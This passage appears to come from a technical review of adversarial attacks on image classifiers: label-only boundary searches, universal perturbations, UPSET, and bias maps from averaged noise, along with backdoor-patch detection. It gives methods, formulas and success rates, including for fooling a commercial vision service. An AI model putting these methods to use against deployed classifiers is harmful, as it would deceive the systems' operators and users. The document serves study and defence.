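The walk takes many queries because the attacker chooses the sideways moves blindly. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) made useful moves more likely. They replaced independent noise in each pixel with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy pattern from computer graphics, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar and many defences filter out fine-grained noise. They also applied a mask that concentrated each move on the pixels where the current picture differed most from the original. Finally, they biased the moves towards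 the gradient of a substitute network. A poor substitute would slow the walk but not make the attack fail outright.

They tested each change on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a random target class for each. An attack succeeded if it brought the L2 distance below 25.89, the distance produced by changing every colour value by 0.05.

| How the attacker chose the moves | Success after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 15,000 |
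|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Substitute gradient | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| Mask | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| Smooth noise | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| Smooth noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% |
| All of these | 10% | 48% | 85% |

Smooth noise and the mask account for most of the improvement, and neither requires a second network. The substitute was weak, since attacks made directly on it transferred successfully for only 9% of the photographs, but its gradient still helped the walk a little. The large effect of smooth noise fits with research on human vision by Greene and colleagues, who reduced the number of trials by replacing pixel noise with patterns built from photographs.

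Brunner and colleagues also tried their attack on Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. After 346 queries, the service labelled a photograph of a person as a bear and returned no label related to people. The change to the image was visible, but the researchers thought it was small enough to fool an unsuspecting person. They accepted any label containing "bear", which is easier than forcing one exact label.

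### One pattern for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed the classifier's gradients to build their universal patterns. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time and adds the current pattern v to each. If the label doesn't change, it finds the smallest extra push that would move the image across the decision boundary, adds that push to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit if necessary. It repeats this until v fools enough of the images.

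Patterns built from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ limit of 10 out of 255, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other photographs, depending on the network. Even a pattern built from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of labels on one network. All of these rates are untargeted, meaning that any change of label counted.

The choice of pattern matters much more than its size. On one network, a universal pattern with an L2 size of 2,000 fooled 85% of images, while random patterns of the same size fooled only 10%. The average of the ImageNet images was also far less effective at comparable sizes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the decision boundary. For many images, they calculated the smallest change that would cross the boundary, and found that most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions.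 A random mixture of the 100 most important directions fooled 38% of new images. The full method did better because it searches for a particularly effective mixture.

The patterns also pushed many images into the same few classes. The researchers called these classes dominant labels and suggested that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The attacker doesn't choose the dominant labels, so a pattern built this way may not help an attacker who needs a specific label.

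### UPSET: one pattern per target class

Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues (2017), in *UPSET and ANGRI*, let the attacker choose. UPSET trains a network R that takes a target class t and produces a pattern R(t), so a ten-class problem has ten patterns. Pixels run from −1 to 1 here, and the altered image is

x′ = clip(x + sR(t))

where s sets the largest possible change and clipping returns every pixel to the allowed range. For a single classifier, training reduces the loss

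L = −log p_t(x′) + w‖R(t)‖²

in which p_t(x′) is the classifier's probability for the target class. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target, and the second penalises large patterns. The weight w therefore sets the price of visible change.

Sarkar and colleagues trained patterns on MNIST with w between 0.01 and 0.2. As w rose, the patterns became smaller and fooled the classifier less often. At w = 0.06, the targeted fooling rate was 70.5% for a small convolutional network. Images already in the target class cannot count as successes. These patterns changed each pixel by an average of 1.29 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, so they were probably easy to see.

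The classes "0" and "1" were the hardest targets to reach. At high values of w, the network stopped producing patterns for them because it could reduce the total loss more by making visible changes only for the easier digits. An average fooling rate can therefore hide targets on which the attack hardly works. A classifier of the same design was harder to fool when it had been trained on noisy, rotated and shifted digits.

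Sarkar and colleagues describe UPSET as a black-box attack because it doesn't require knowledge of the classifier's internals. But its loss uses the classifier's probabilities, and training R in the usual way also requires passing gradients back through the classifier. An attacker with only labels could do neither, and would have to train the patterns on another network and hope they transfer. Transfer depended heavily on the design of the two networks. The MNIST patterns that scored 70.5% on the network they were trained against scored 67.5% on a larger convolutional network, but only 9.6% on one without convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, patterns scored 90% to 97% on the networks they were trained against, and as little as 5% on others.

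### Turning labels into distances

A label-only attacker who wants to improve a pattern gradually needs some number that changes when the pattern changes slightly. Cheng and colleagues found one in the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker moves an image x in a direction θ until its label y changes. The distance travelled is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

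For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = t. Although f returns only labels, g is a real number that usually changes smoothly with the direction θ.

The attacker can measure g with a coarse search followed by a binary search. For our handwritten 3, the attacker might test distances of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on. If the label is still "3" at 2.5 but changes by 3.0, the boundary lies between those distances. The attacker then tests 2.75, keeps the half that contains the boundary and continues halving. Nine halvings locate the boundary to within 0.001, for a total of 15 queries. The coarse search is necessary because a line can cross several regions, and a binary search over its whole length might find a later crossing instead of the first.

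If the distance in this direction is 2.850 and a slightly tilted direction gives 2.846, the attacker knows that the tilt helps. To find good tilts without testing every pixel, the attacker draws a random Gaussian vector u and calculates

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β × u

where β is a small number. The fraction is approximately u·∇g, the rate at which the distance changes as the direction tilts towards u. Multiplying by u and averaging over many random draws gives the gradient ∇g, because the components of u are independent and have variance one. As with the averages of labelled noise in vision experiments, random patterns weighted by the responses to them reveal a gradient. The attacker then moves θ a little in the opposite direction, to shorten the distance, and repeats.

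Cheng and colleagues averaged over 20 random vectors at each step, so each step took at least 21 distance measurements. *Sign-OPT* (2019) reduced the number of queries by checking only whether each small change in direction made the distance longer or shorter.

Neither the distance method nor the Boundary Attack was clearly better across datasets and query budgets. In a targeted test on MNIST, the distance method reached an average L2 change of 1.85 after about 46,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 192,000 to reach 1.87. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack eventually found slightly smaller changes. In Brunner and colleagues' ImageNet test, the distance method succeeded on 7% of images within 15,000 queries, compared with 33% for the ordinary Boundary Attack.

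### A universal pattern from labels alone

Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, applied the same idea to many images at once. They looked for one direction θ that, at some strength λ, changes the labels of most images. For a set of N images and a required share p, the quantity to minimise is

h(θ, p) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(xᵢ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(xᵢ) for at least pN of the images

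Their simplest version required every image to change its label, but it was hard to minimise. One likely reason is that the result depends only on the image whose label is hardest to change, so improvements on the other images don't affect it.

They tried two alternatives. ProbAttack uses the definition above with p below one, which allows it to ignore the most stubborn images. NormAttack measures the distance to the boundary separately for each image along the shared direction, and then combines the distances into a single number with a norm, such as the root of the sum of their squares. The two can disagree about whether a tilt is an improvement, as an invented example with five images shows:

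| Direction | Distance for each image | Every image must change | ProbAttack, 80% must change | NormAttack, root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting direction | 1, 2, 2, 3, 10 | 10 | 3 | 10.9 |
| Tilt A | 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 | 8 | 3 | 9.1 |
| Tilt B | 1, 2, 2, 2.5, 11 | 11 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

Tilt A moves the hardest image closer to its boundary. This improves NormAttack's objective but leaves ProbAttack's unchanged, because ProbAttack needs only four of the five images to cross. Tilt B moves the fourth image closer to its boundary but the fifth farther away, so ProbAttack accepts it and NormAttack rejects it. ProbAttack's objective therefore matches the attacker's goal more directly, while NormAttack's responds to small improvements on any image, which may make it easier to optimise.

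Both versions measure distances by binary search and improve the direction with random vectors, as Cheng and colleagues did. Each measurement takes more queries as the number of images grows. With 100 images and ten halvings, one measurement takes about 1,000 queries, and estimating a gradient requires at least two measurements. Hogan and Kailkhura don't report how many queries their attack used.

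They tested the patterns on a CIFAR-10 network that was 82.5% accurate. They scaled each pattern to various strengths, added it to 1,000 random images and counted how many labels changed. A pattern's strength was its L2 size divided by the average L2 size of a CIFAR-10 image. NormAttack achieved high fooling rates with changes that the researchers describe as nearly imperceptible, and stronger patterns raised the rate further.

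The highest rates are weak evidence of a pattern's quality. Hogan and Kailkhura point out that with ten classes, random guessing would change about 90% of the labels. Giving every image the same label would also change about 90%, provided the classifier's original predictions were evenly spread over the classes. A pattern strong enough to overwhelm the images could therefore reach 90% without exploiting any particular weakness, so the results at low strength are more informative.

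The test was also untargeted, so it did not measure how often an attacker could obtain a chosen class such as "frog". Cheng and colleagues' targeted version replaces the condition f(x) ≠ y with f(x) = t. The same change would in principle give one pattern per target class from labels alone, but Hogan and Kailkhura did not test this.

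## How the bias maps were made in 2019

Making a bias map involves no search, so Borji and Lin could have prepared all their noise images in advance. In most earlier label-only attacks, each query depended on the answers to previous ones. The drawback is that Borji and Lin needed millions of queries. They posted the work in 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### From noise to ten maps

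To make maps for MNIST, the attacker sends the classifier 28×28 images of white noise, in which every pixel takes a random value unrelated to its neighbours. If the classifier labels an image "3", for example, the attacker adds it, pixel by pixel, to a running total for 3 and raises the count of 3s by one. The attacker can then discard the image. After the last query, the attacker divides each total by its count, which gives ten average images, one per digit.

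Borji and Lin write that they used one million noise images for the digits, but the counts they print above their maps add up to exactly ten million.

The researchers illustrated the idea with networks that distinguished only two digits, such as 1 and 7, using about ten million trials. In some of these trials, they mixed the noise with a real digit, which made up as much as 30% of the picture. The template grew fainter as the digit's share fell, but even with pure noise it resembled the one from the 30% mix.

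Averaging noise also works on single units inside a network if researchers can record their responses. Borji and Lin fed in a million random patterns and used the responses to estimate what each unit detects. In the first layer, the estimates matched the filters the network had learned from real pictures. This fits Chichilnisky's proof, because a first-layer unit responds to a weighted sum of pixels, which is much simpler than what a whole network computes.

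The main MNIST network has 20 filters in its first layer and 50 in its second, each covering 5×5 values. Its maps for 0 to 7 are easy to recognise as digits. When Borji and Lin fed all ten maps back to the network, it labelled each one as the digit it stood for, except the map for 8, which it labelled "2".

Borji and Lin tried weighting each noise image by the network's confidence in its label, and also tried keeping only the images with high confidence. Neither change made a significant difference to the maps, so an attacker who sees only labels seems to lose little by not having confidence scores.

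### Most noise gets the same label

The network labelled 92% of the noise "8" and only 0.003% of it "1". Borji and Lin also made maps for three other MNIST classifiers, whose labels were also uneven. These were logistic regression, which gives each pixel a fixed weight for each digit and adds up the results; a multilayer perceptron with 1,000 units, each connected to every pixel; and a recurrent network, which processes the image as a sequence.

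| Classifier | Noise images | Most common label | Next most common | Rarest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 million | "8", 91.5% | "2", 6.1% | "1", 326 images |
| Logistic regression | 10 million | "6", 56.0% | "2", 22.9% | "9", 32 images |
| Multilayer perceptron | 10 million | "8", 86.2% | "0", 10.6% | "1", "4", "5" and "6", none |
| Recurrent network | 100 million | "3", 73.0% | "2", 14.6% | "1", "4" and "7", none |

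Borji and Lin suggest that "8" is so common because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. That can't be the whole explanation, since logistic regression labelled most of the noise "6" and the recurrent network labelled most of it "3".

Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found an even stronger preference on CIFAR-10, where a network labelled nearly all random noise "bird". Dai retrained the network from different random starting weights and tried other designs, and the noise was still labelled "bird". The constant that the last layer adds to each class's score does not seem to explain this. If noise barely activated the filters, the class with the largest constant would win, but "bird" did not have the largest constant, and the part of the score that depends on the image was not small. Dai concluded that the preference probably comes from the dataset, but did not find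 out what about the bird pictures causes it. On MNIST, the differences between classifiers suggest that the design or the training run matters as well.

The network labels 92% of the noise "8", which helps explain why the map for 8 is so poor. Weighted by their counts, the ten maps average to the even grey of all the noise, so the map for 8 must be close to that grey. Its small departures from grey are a faint negative of the other maps, mainly those for 2 and 3. The network labels this nearly even grey "2", but it labels most noise with the same average brightness "8". The label "8" therefore seems to come from the graininess of the noise, which averaging removes.

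Rare labels have few images to average. Averaging n noise images reduces the random variation in each pixel to 1/√n of its original size, which is 5.5% for the 326 images labelled "1". But noise has to match the network's template for 1 unusually well to get that label, so each of these images is more informative than a typical image labelled "8". If the network were a linear observer and the noise were Gaussian, the average of the 326 images would have a correlation of about 0.94 with the true template. This may be why the map for 1 is still recognisable.

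Borji and Lin also report that maps start to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images, and give the maps for 0, 1 and 2 as examples. This is hard to reconcile with their own counts, because at those rates 10,000 noise images would include about 600 labelled "2", four labelled "0" and most likely none labelled "1". They may have used a different network or different noise, or 10,000 may be the number of images per map. An attacker would need about 31 million queries to the network in the table to collect 1,000 images labelled "1".

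### How much information the maps carry

Borji and Lin tested how much the maps reveal about real digits by using them as a simple classifier. They multiplied a test digit by each map, pixel by pixel, added up the products and chose the map with the largest total. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The convolutional network's maps labelled 25.8% of MNIST's test digits correctly. The maps from logistic regression don't look like digits, but they scored 47.6%. Borji and Lin also tried two templates that an attacker with only noise and labels couldn't obtain. The mean digits, averages of the real training images of each digit, scored 63.1%, and the weights of the logistic regression scored 83.8%.

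Averaging noise works best on classifiers like logistic regression, which has one fixed template per digit. A deep network's template depends on the input. *Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives the template that a network effectively applies to each input, and its MNIST examples show that the template for "0" changes from one image of a 0 to another. The gradient formula for Gaussian noise implies that averaging noise can at best recover something like the template that applies to images near grey.

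The convolutional network's maps look more like digits than those of the other three classifiers. Borji and Lin suggest that such networks may extract features in the same way as human vision. The network's layout could also explain the resemblance, since its filters and pooling layers combine neighbouring pixels, which may be enough to give its maps smooth, stroke-like shapes. Logistic regression can give neighbouring pixels very different weights, so its map can separate the digits fairly well even if it looks jumbled.

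On CIFAR-10, even a convolutional network's maps look nothing like their classes. Borji and Lin, who made the maps from one million noise images, suggest that this is because the photographs are poorly aligned. MNIST's digits are centred and similar in size, but a frog can be anywhere in the picture and face any direction. Used as templates, the maps still reached 23.7% accuracy, compared with 28.7% for the mean photographs. Their improvement over guessing was about three quarters of the mean photographs' improvement, compared with 30% on MNIST. However, the mean photographs are blurry, so they are a much weaker standard than the mean digits.

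Template accuracy is only an indirect guide to how useful a map is in an attack, because it measures how well the maps match real pictures, while the attacker needs the map to change the network's label. The MNIST network gave nine of its ten maps the right label, even though those maps labelled only a quarter of real digits correctly.

### Noise that contains faint digits

Borji and Lin tried to reduce the number of queries by giving the noise some structure. They built Gabor-wavelet noise as Greene and colleagues had done, but from MNIST's 60,000 training digits and without the genetic algorithm. They used 960 wavelets and kept 250 combinations that account for 96% of the variation between digits. Each noise image therefore depends on 250 random numbers instead of 784.

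With one million Gabor noise images, the maps scored 35.5% on MNIST, up from 25.8% with white noise, and 41.2% on Fashion-MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, Gabor noise lowered the score from 23.7% to 21.7%. The CIFAR-10 version kept 600 combinations for each of the three colour channels, or 1,800 random numbers instead of 3,072, so it simplified the problem less than the MNIST version.

Borji and Lin report that the new maps resemble their classes even more closely than the white-noise maps do. But noise built from digits tends to produce digit-like averages whatever the network does, because correlated noise smears the average. The rise in template accuracy on MNIST is stronger evidence, because a map scores well only if it differs from the other nine in the right places.

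The labels are also uneven with Gabor noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the network labelled 484,047 of the million noise images "bag", but only 203 "sneaker" and 3 "sandal". Averaging the three "sandal" images still leaves 58% of the random variation in each pixel, compared with 0.14% for the "bag" images. By the same rough calculation that gave 0.94 for the MNIST map for 1, the sandal map would have a correlation of only about 0.46 with the true template, because of the noise left over from the three images. Collecting 1,000 images labelled "sandal" would take more than 300 million queries.

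One way around this problem is to centre the noise on an ambiguous picture instead of on grey. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* applies this method to a network that labels faces as male or female. The researchers morphed an average female face into an average male one in 500 steps and picked the face to which the network gave a 54% probability of being female. They added patterned noise to that face on every trial. Both labels are likely to be common near such a point, so fewer queries are wasted. The researchers used the network's probabilities to find the face, but an attacker with only labels could find a similar point with a binary search between two pictures that get different labels. This requires a picture that already gets the target label.

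Borji and Lin needed the fewest images when they generated the noise with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. Theirs compressed each MNIST digit into nine numbers. They trained it for only two passes through the data so that it would produce faint, imperfect digits when given random numbers. They did the same with a variational autoencoder, a related type designed to generate new images. With either kind, about 100 generated images, an average of ten per digit, were enough to make recognisable maps. Borji and Lin judged these maps by appearance and did not report template scores for them.

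| Noise for the MNIST maps | Unlabelled pictures used | Random numbers per image | Noise images | Template accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | None | 784 | 10 million | 25.8% |
| Gabor noise | 60,000 digits | 250 | 1 million | 35.5% |
| Autoencoder | MNIST digits | 9 | About 100 | – |

Borji and Lin say that their attack needs only hard labels and makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs. This is true of white noise, for which the attacker needs to know little more than the image size, but not of the two more efficient methods, which rely on unlabelled pictures similar to those the classifier was built for. In these experiments, the pictures came from the same collection the researchers had used to train the classifier. An outside attacker would probably have fewer and less similar pictures.

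An attacker with 60,000 unlabelled digits could also take a simpler approach: send the digits themselves to the classifier and average them by the label it returns. The network is right about 99% of the time, so these averages would nearly match the mean digits, which scored 63.1% as templates. This would take 60,000 queries instead of a million. Borji and Lin describe mean images as requiring labelled data, but the classifier can supply the labels. Bias maps therefore make most sense for an attacker who has no suitable pictures, or who finds a mean digit too easy to see when blended into another image.

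### Maps for a thousand classes

Borji and Lin also made maps for seven networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they used one million Gabor noise images, built from CIFAR-10 photographs. They then tested the maps as templates on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Random guessing would label about 50 of them correctly, or 0.1%.

| Network | Photographs labelled correctly | Accuracy | Classes with no noise images |
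|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 0.180% | 564 |
| ResNet-101 | 76 | 0.152% | 539 |
| DenseNet-201 | 59 | 0.118% | 998 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 52 | 0.104% | 999 |
| GoogLeNet | 51 | 0.102% | 999 |
| MNASNet 1.3 | 41 | 0.082% | 922 |
| VGG-19 | 37 | 0.074% | 994 |

Chance alone would typically move these results by about seven photographs in either direction. The results for the two ResNets are clearly above chance, but luck could explain the other five, including the two below 50.

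The empty classes are a more serious problem for an attacker. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each put all one million noise images into a single class, so each gave only one map. Even with ResNet-152, an attacker would have no map for more than half of the possible targets, and some of the other maps may come from only a few images.

Borji and Lin expect better results with more samples and a better way of comparing photographs with maps. They fed the networks noise images of 32×32 pixels, but the networks had been trained on images of 224×224, which may account for some of the empty classes. Processing a million of the small images took about two minutes on one graphics processor, so computing time was not an obstacle. An attacker sending a million queries to someone else's service could also face fees and limits.

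### Finding patches planted in training data

The same maps can help someone check a network for tampering. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark to some training pictures and gives them a wrong label. The trained network works normally on ordinary pictures but returns the attacker's label when the mark is present.

Borji and Lin planted three such marks. In one set of MNIST training images, they put a 3×3 x-shaped patch in the top-left corner of half the 0s and relabelled those digits as 1. In another, they put a c-shaped patch in the top-right corner of half the 8s and relabelled them as 9. On CIFAR-10, they put an H-shaped patch on half the birds and relabelled them as cats. The MNIST networks still classified clean test digits almost perfectly but mislabelled the patched ones.

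The maps for the tampered networks had a strong spot where the patch had been, and otherwise resembled the maps of the clean network. This is expected, because noise that happens to be bright where the patch was is more likely to get the attacker's label, so those pixels stand out in the average. Borji and Lin also averaged the gradients of each MNIST network over its training images. The patch showed up there too, but less clearly, even though this check requires access to both the network and the training data.

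These tests covered only a few networks, the patches were visible and always in the same position, and the researchers looked for them by eye. The uneven labels are also a limitation here, because if the network gives the attacker's label to hardly any noise images, there may be no usable map to search for the patch.

Borji (2020), in *Adversarial examples are useful too!*, replaced the random search with gradients. The defender starts with a blank image, white noise or an unlabelled picture x and repeatedly applies

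x ← clip(x − ε × sign(∇J(x, t)))

where J(x, t) is the network's loss, which falls as the target class t becomes more likely. Each step shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the target more likely, and clipping keeps the pixels within the allowed range. The defender then sorts the altered images by label and averages them as before. Borji calls these averages bias maps too, although they come from images deliberately pushed towards each class rather than from raw noise.

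With 1,000 images for each of the ten digits, this takes 10,000 images instead of millions. Each image went through about ten steps, which makes roughly 100,000 gradient calculations, still far less work than before. In one test, a single blank image per digit was enough to reveal the patch. The method requires full access to the network, so an attacker who sees only labels can't use it, but a defender checking their own network usually has that access. The defender also needs a clean network for comparison.

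Borji tested the method on MNIST with four pairs of digits, such as 8s relabelled as 9s. In each case the patch stood out in the map for the digit the attacker wanted. The distance between the tampered and clean networks' maps was also largest for one of the two digits involved, so a defender could use it to avoid inspecting every map by eye. Another version of the method, which pushes images away from one digit and towards another, can show both the digit the attacker altered and the label the attacker wanted. When Borji placed the patches at random positions, c-shaped marks appeared all over the map for 9.

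Fainter changes were harder to find. Borji tried doubling the brightness of the digit and, separately, adding a faint copy of an image from the target class. The maps for 9 seemed to differ somewhat more than the others, but not clearly. However, the tampered networks gave the attacker's label to only a tiny fraction of the altered digits, so the backdoors had barely worked. A faint mark that reliably triggers the wrong label might leave a clearer trace in the maps.

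## Adding the maps to images: fooling rate against visibility

In their main text, Borji and Lin report that blending in a bias map at a weight of 0.8 makes the network return the map's class for 21% of handwritten digits. At that weight, the picture is one fifth digit and four fifths map. A rate of 10% would mean the map had no effect. The supplement gives the results at all eleven weights, which make the attack look weaker than the 21% figure alone does.

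### Fooling rates at eleven blending weights

Borji and Lin tested the convolutional MNIST network from the earlier experiments. They started with either a real digit or white noise, then blended in either the bias map for the target digit or the mean digit, the average of the real training images of that digit. An attack succeeds if the network returns the target digit, and the fooling rates are calculated over all images.

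| Blending weight (γ) | Digit with bias map | Digit with mean digit | Noise with bias map | Noise with mean digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 12.7% |
| 0.2 | 10.0% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.4 | 10.1% | 14.9% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 84.2% |
| 0.6 | 10.5% | 53.4% | 27.1% | 98.6% |
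| 0.7 | 12.3% | 83.0% | 42.9% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 21.4% | 99.4% | 66.6% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 58.7% | 100% | 74.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

On real digits, the map has almost no effect until it makes up most of the picture. The fooling rate is 10.2% at a weight of 0.5 and 12.3% at 0.7, and more than four fifths of the total rise occurs between weights of 0.8 and 1.

The 21% at γ = 0.8 is for pictures that are one fifth digit and four fifths map. In the table, γ must be the weight on the map, because the rate at γ = 0 is the 10% expected of unaltered digits. The main text, however, refers to the mixing formula that puts γ on the original picture, so that 0.8 would mean four fifths digit and one fifth map, a much subtler attack. That mixture corresponds to γ = 0.2 in the table, where the rate is 10.0%.

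### Leaving out the digits that already had the target label

With the same correction as before, which subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.9, the rates give the share of the other digits that the attack converts:

| Blending weight (γ) | Other digits converted by the bias map | Other digits converted by the mean digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 48.2% |
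| 0.7 | 2.6% | 81.1% |
| 0.8 | 12.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.9 | 54.1% | 100% |

The 21% therefore corresponds to about 13% of the digits the attacker needed to change. At a weight of 0.5, the map converts about one digit in 450.

The correction assumes that digits already in the target class keep their label. If they all lost it, the map would have converted 23.8% of the other digits at a weight of 0.8. The true figure is probably much closer to 13%, because blending the map for 3 into a real 3 should usually favour the label "3".

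Even at γ = 1, the bias maps reach a fooling rate of only 90%. The input is then just the map, and the network mislabels the map for 8, so the attack fails on every image for that target but always succeeds for the other nine. The mean digits reach 100% because the network labels all ten correctly.

The table gives only averages, and the rates for individual targets could differ widely. For example, the 21.4% average at 0.8 could come from one map that worked on every digit and nine that averaged 12.7%, barely above the starting level. An attacker who needs one particular label can't tell from the table how well the map for that label works.

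### How much of the effect comes from fading

Blending in plain grey would show how much fading alone changes the labels. Borji and Lin did not run this check, but its effect on these averages is predictable. The same greyed-out digits would be used for all ten targets, and the network gives each digit one label, so the ten rates would add up to 100% and average 10% at every weight. The 21.4% can't come from fading alone, so the maps do push some digits towards the maps' own classes.

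A grey control would still show how much the fading helps. The closest experiment in the paper blends digits with white noise, and the network's accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the share of noise changes. But noise also adds grain, which this network tends to label "8", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fading.

Fading probably matters a lot, because the maps are faint. Suppose the noise ranged evenly from black to white and Borji and Lin didn't stretch the maps' contrast (they don't mention doing so). A calculation like the one for a linear observer then suggests that a map would differ from mid-grey by no more than about 0.05 at a typical pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps for the two most common labels, "8" and "2", would differ from mid-grey by about 0.02 or less.

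At γ = 0.8, the strokes are at about 0.6 and the background at about 0.4. The map's own pattern adds variations of at most about 0.04, so nearly all of the visible change would be the shift towards grey. A person would see a washed-out digit on grey, obviously unlike a normal MNIST image but still easy to read.

Removing the grey and restoring the digit's contrast would give the original digit plus four times the map's difference from grey, a change of up to 0.2 at a typical pixel. At γ = 0.9 the factor is nine, and the change could reach 0.45. An attacker could add such a pattern directly and leave the digit at full strength. Borji and Lin did not test this, so it is unclear whether the pattern can fool the network when the digit is at full strength or only when the digit is pale.

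Their paper also gives no distance between the original and altered images, although Sarkar and colleagues had already reported how UPSET's fooling rate fell as its patterns shrank. At a weight of 0.16, a nearly grey map changes a digit about as much as the Boundary Attack does, but the bias map still has no measurable effect. At a weight of 0.8, the change to the digit is five times as large.

### Bias maps compared with mean digits

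At a weight of 0.8, the mean digit has a fooling rate of 99.4%, against 21.4% for the bias map. Borji and Lin acknowledge this but point out that the mean digit is much easier to see. However, an attacker using the mean digit would not need such a high weight. Interpolation between the rows of the table suggests that the mean digit reaches 21.4% at a weight of about 0.45, and 58.7% at about 0.62. A fairer test would compare how altered the pictures look when both methods have the same fooling rate.

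For a rough estimate of the change, suppose a digit is purely black and white, with one pixel in eight white, which is about the proportion of ink in MNIST. Its L2 distance from mid-grey is √(784 × 0.25) = 14, so a nearly grey map at a weight of 0.8 changes the picture by about 11.2. If all digits have the same amount of ink, the squared L2 length is 98 for the original and at most 98 for the mean digit. Neither has negative pixels, so the squared distance between them is at most the sum of these, 196, and the distance is at most 14. At a weight of 0.45, the mean digit therefore changes the picture by at most 6.3.

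At the same fooling rate, the mean digit changes the image clearly less than the grey map does under L2. The two are close under L∞, because the grey map changes every pixel by about 0.4 and the mean digit can change a single pixel by up to 0.45.

Neither distance reflects how different the two pictures look. The mean digit adds a blurry second digit, such as an 8 behind the 3, while the bias map mostly turns the picture grey. Viewers might disagree about whether the blurry 8 or a grey picture in a set of black ones is more suspicious. The claim that bias maps are less visible may be true at equal weights, but it is untested at equal fooling rates.

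### Why noise is easier to steer

Borji and Lin describe one result, a fooling rate of 20.7% at a weight of 0.5, as "perceptually negligible", but it is for pictures that began as white noise. On real digits, the same weight gives 10.2%. A reader could easily conclude that a barely visible map fools the network on a fifth of digits, because the two results appear close together in the paper and 20.7% is almost the same as the 21% for digits.

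A caption in the paper also says that adding the map turns noise into the target digit in almost all cases. Its example uses a weight of 0.8, but the table gives 66.6% at that weight.

Noise is easier to steer partly because it contains no strokes that support another label. A linear observer with two equally common labels shows the difference. As before, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel. The map for one label lies about 0.8σ from grey along the observer's template, while a noise image typically lies within about σ of grey in that direction, on either side. Blending in the map at a weight of 0.5 raises the share of noise images with the target label from 50% to 79%. A real digit may lie much further away, say 5σ on the wrong side. The map changes its label only when

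0.8γ > 5(1 − γ)

which requires a weight above 0.86. This would also explain why the fooling rate for digits stays flat for so long and then rises steeply.

The map is also better suited to noise, because it estimates the gradient near grey and not near a handwritten digit.

Steering the classifier on noise is of little use to most attackers. They want a person to see one thing and the classifier to return another, but a person sees no particular digit in noise.

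### Changing activations inside a CIFAR-10 network

Borji and Lin report a subtler attack on colour photographs, but it relies on the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They sent noise images through a CIFAR-10 network and averaged the sixth convolutional layer's activations over the images it labelled "car". Adding this average to a photograph of a frog made the network label it "car", and they describe the change as almost imperceptible.

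They ran the same test with two earlier layers and with the noise images themselves. "Cat" and "bird" were easy targets, "horse" was harder, and the most effective layer depended on the class. In these tests γ is the share of the real photograph, so the curves run in the opposite direction from the MNIST results. The rates leave out photographs already in the target class, so the curves have no 10% starting level.

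An attacker who sees only labels could not compute the average, because labels don't reveal activations, and using it may require even more access. According to the network's published layout, the sixth layer produces 16,384 numbers per image, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072, so an attacker can't simply add the average to the photograph. Borji and Lin write of adding information to the input image or to its activations, but don't explain how they matched the sizes. If they added the average inside the network, the photograph itself never changed, so its appearance can't be used to judge how visible a real attack would be.

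They also steered the MNIST network by changing its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its results. Raising the biases in the fully connected layer, in proportion to its activations, made the network return the target digit for noisier pictures. Doing the same in the first convolutional layer almost always made recognition worse for every digit. Someone who can edit a network like this doesn't need a label-only attack.

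### How much change people notice

Borji and Lin did not ask people to judge their altered digits, but *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) had reported such a test on MNIST several years earlier. In that test, 349 workers on Mechanical Turk each saw three original or altered digits. In the part that varied how strongly the attack changed each pixel, 203 people recognised 96% of the pictures as digits and named 95% correctly.

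That experiment measured whether people could still read the digits, and keeping a digit readable is easier than hiding the change. A blended digit at a weight of 0.8 might well pass the same test, since pale strokes on grey are readable, but people would almost certainly notice the alteration if asked to look for one.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to spot altered photographs of birds. Each person saw ten photographs, each in its original form and with changes held to L∞ limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. People usually missed the smallest changes, noticed most of those at a limit of 4, and noticed more than 80% at 8. A limit of 8 is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over a black background, a nearly grey bias map stays within that limit only up to a weight of about 0.06.

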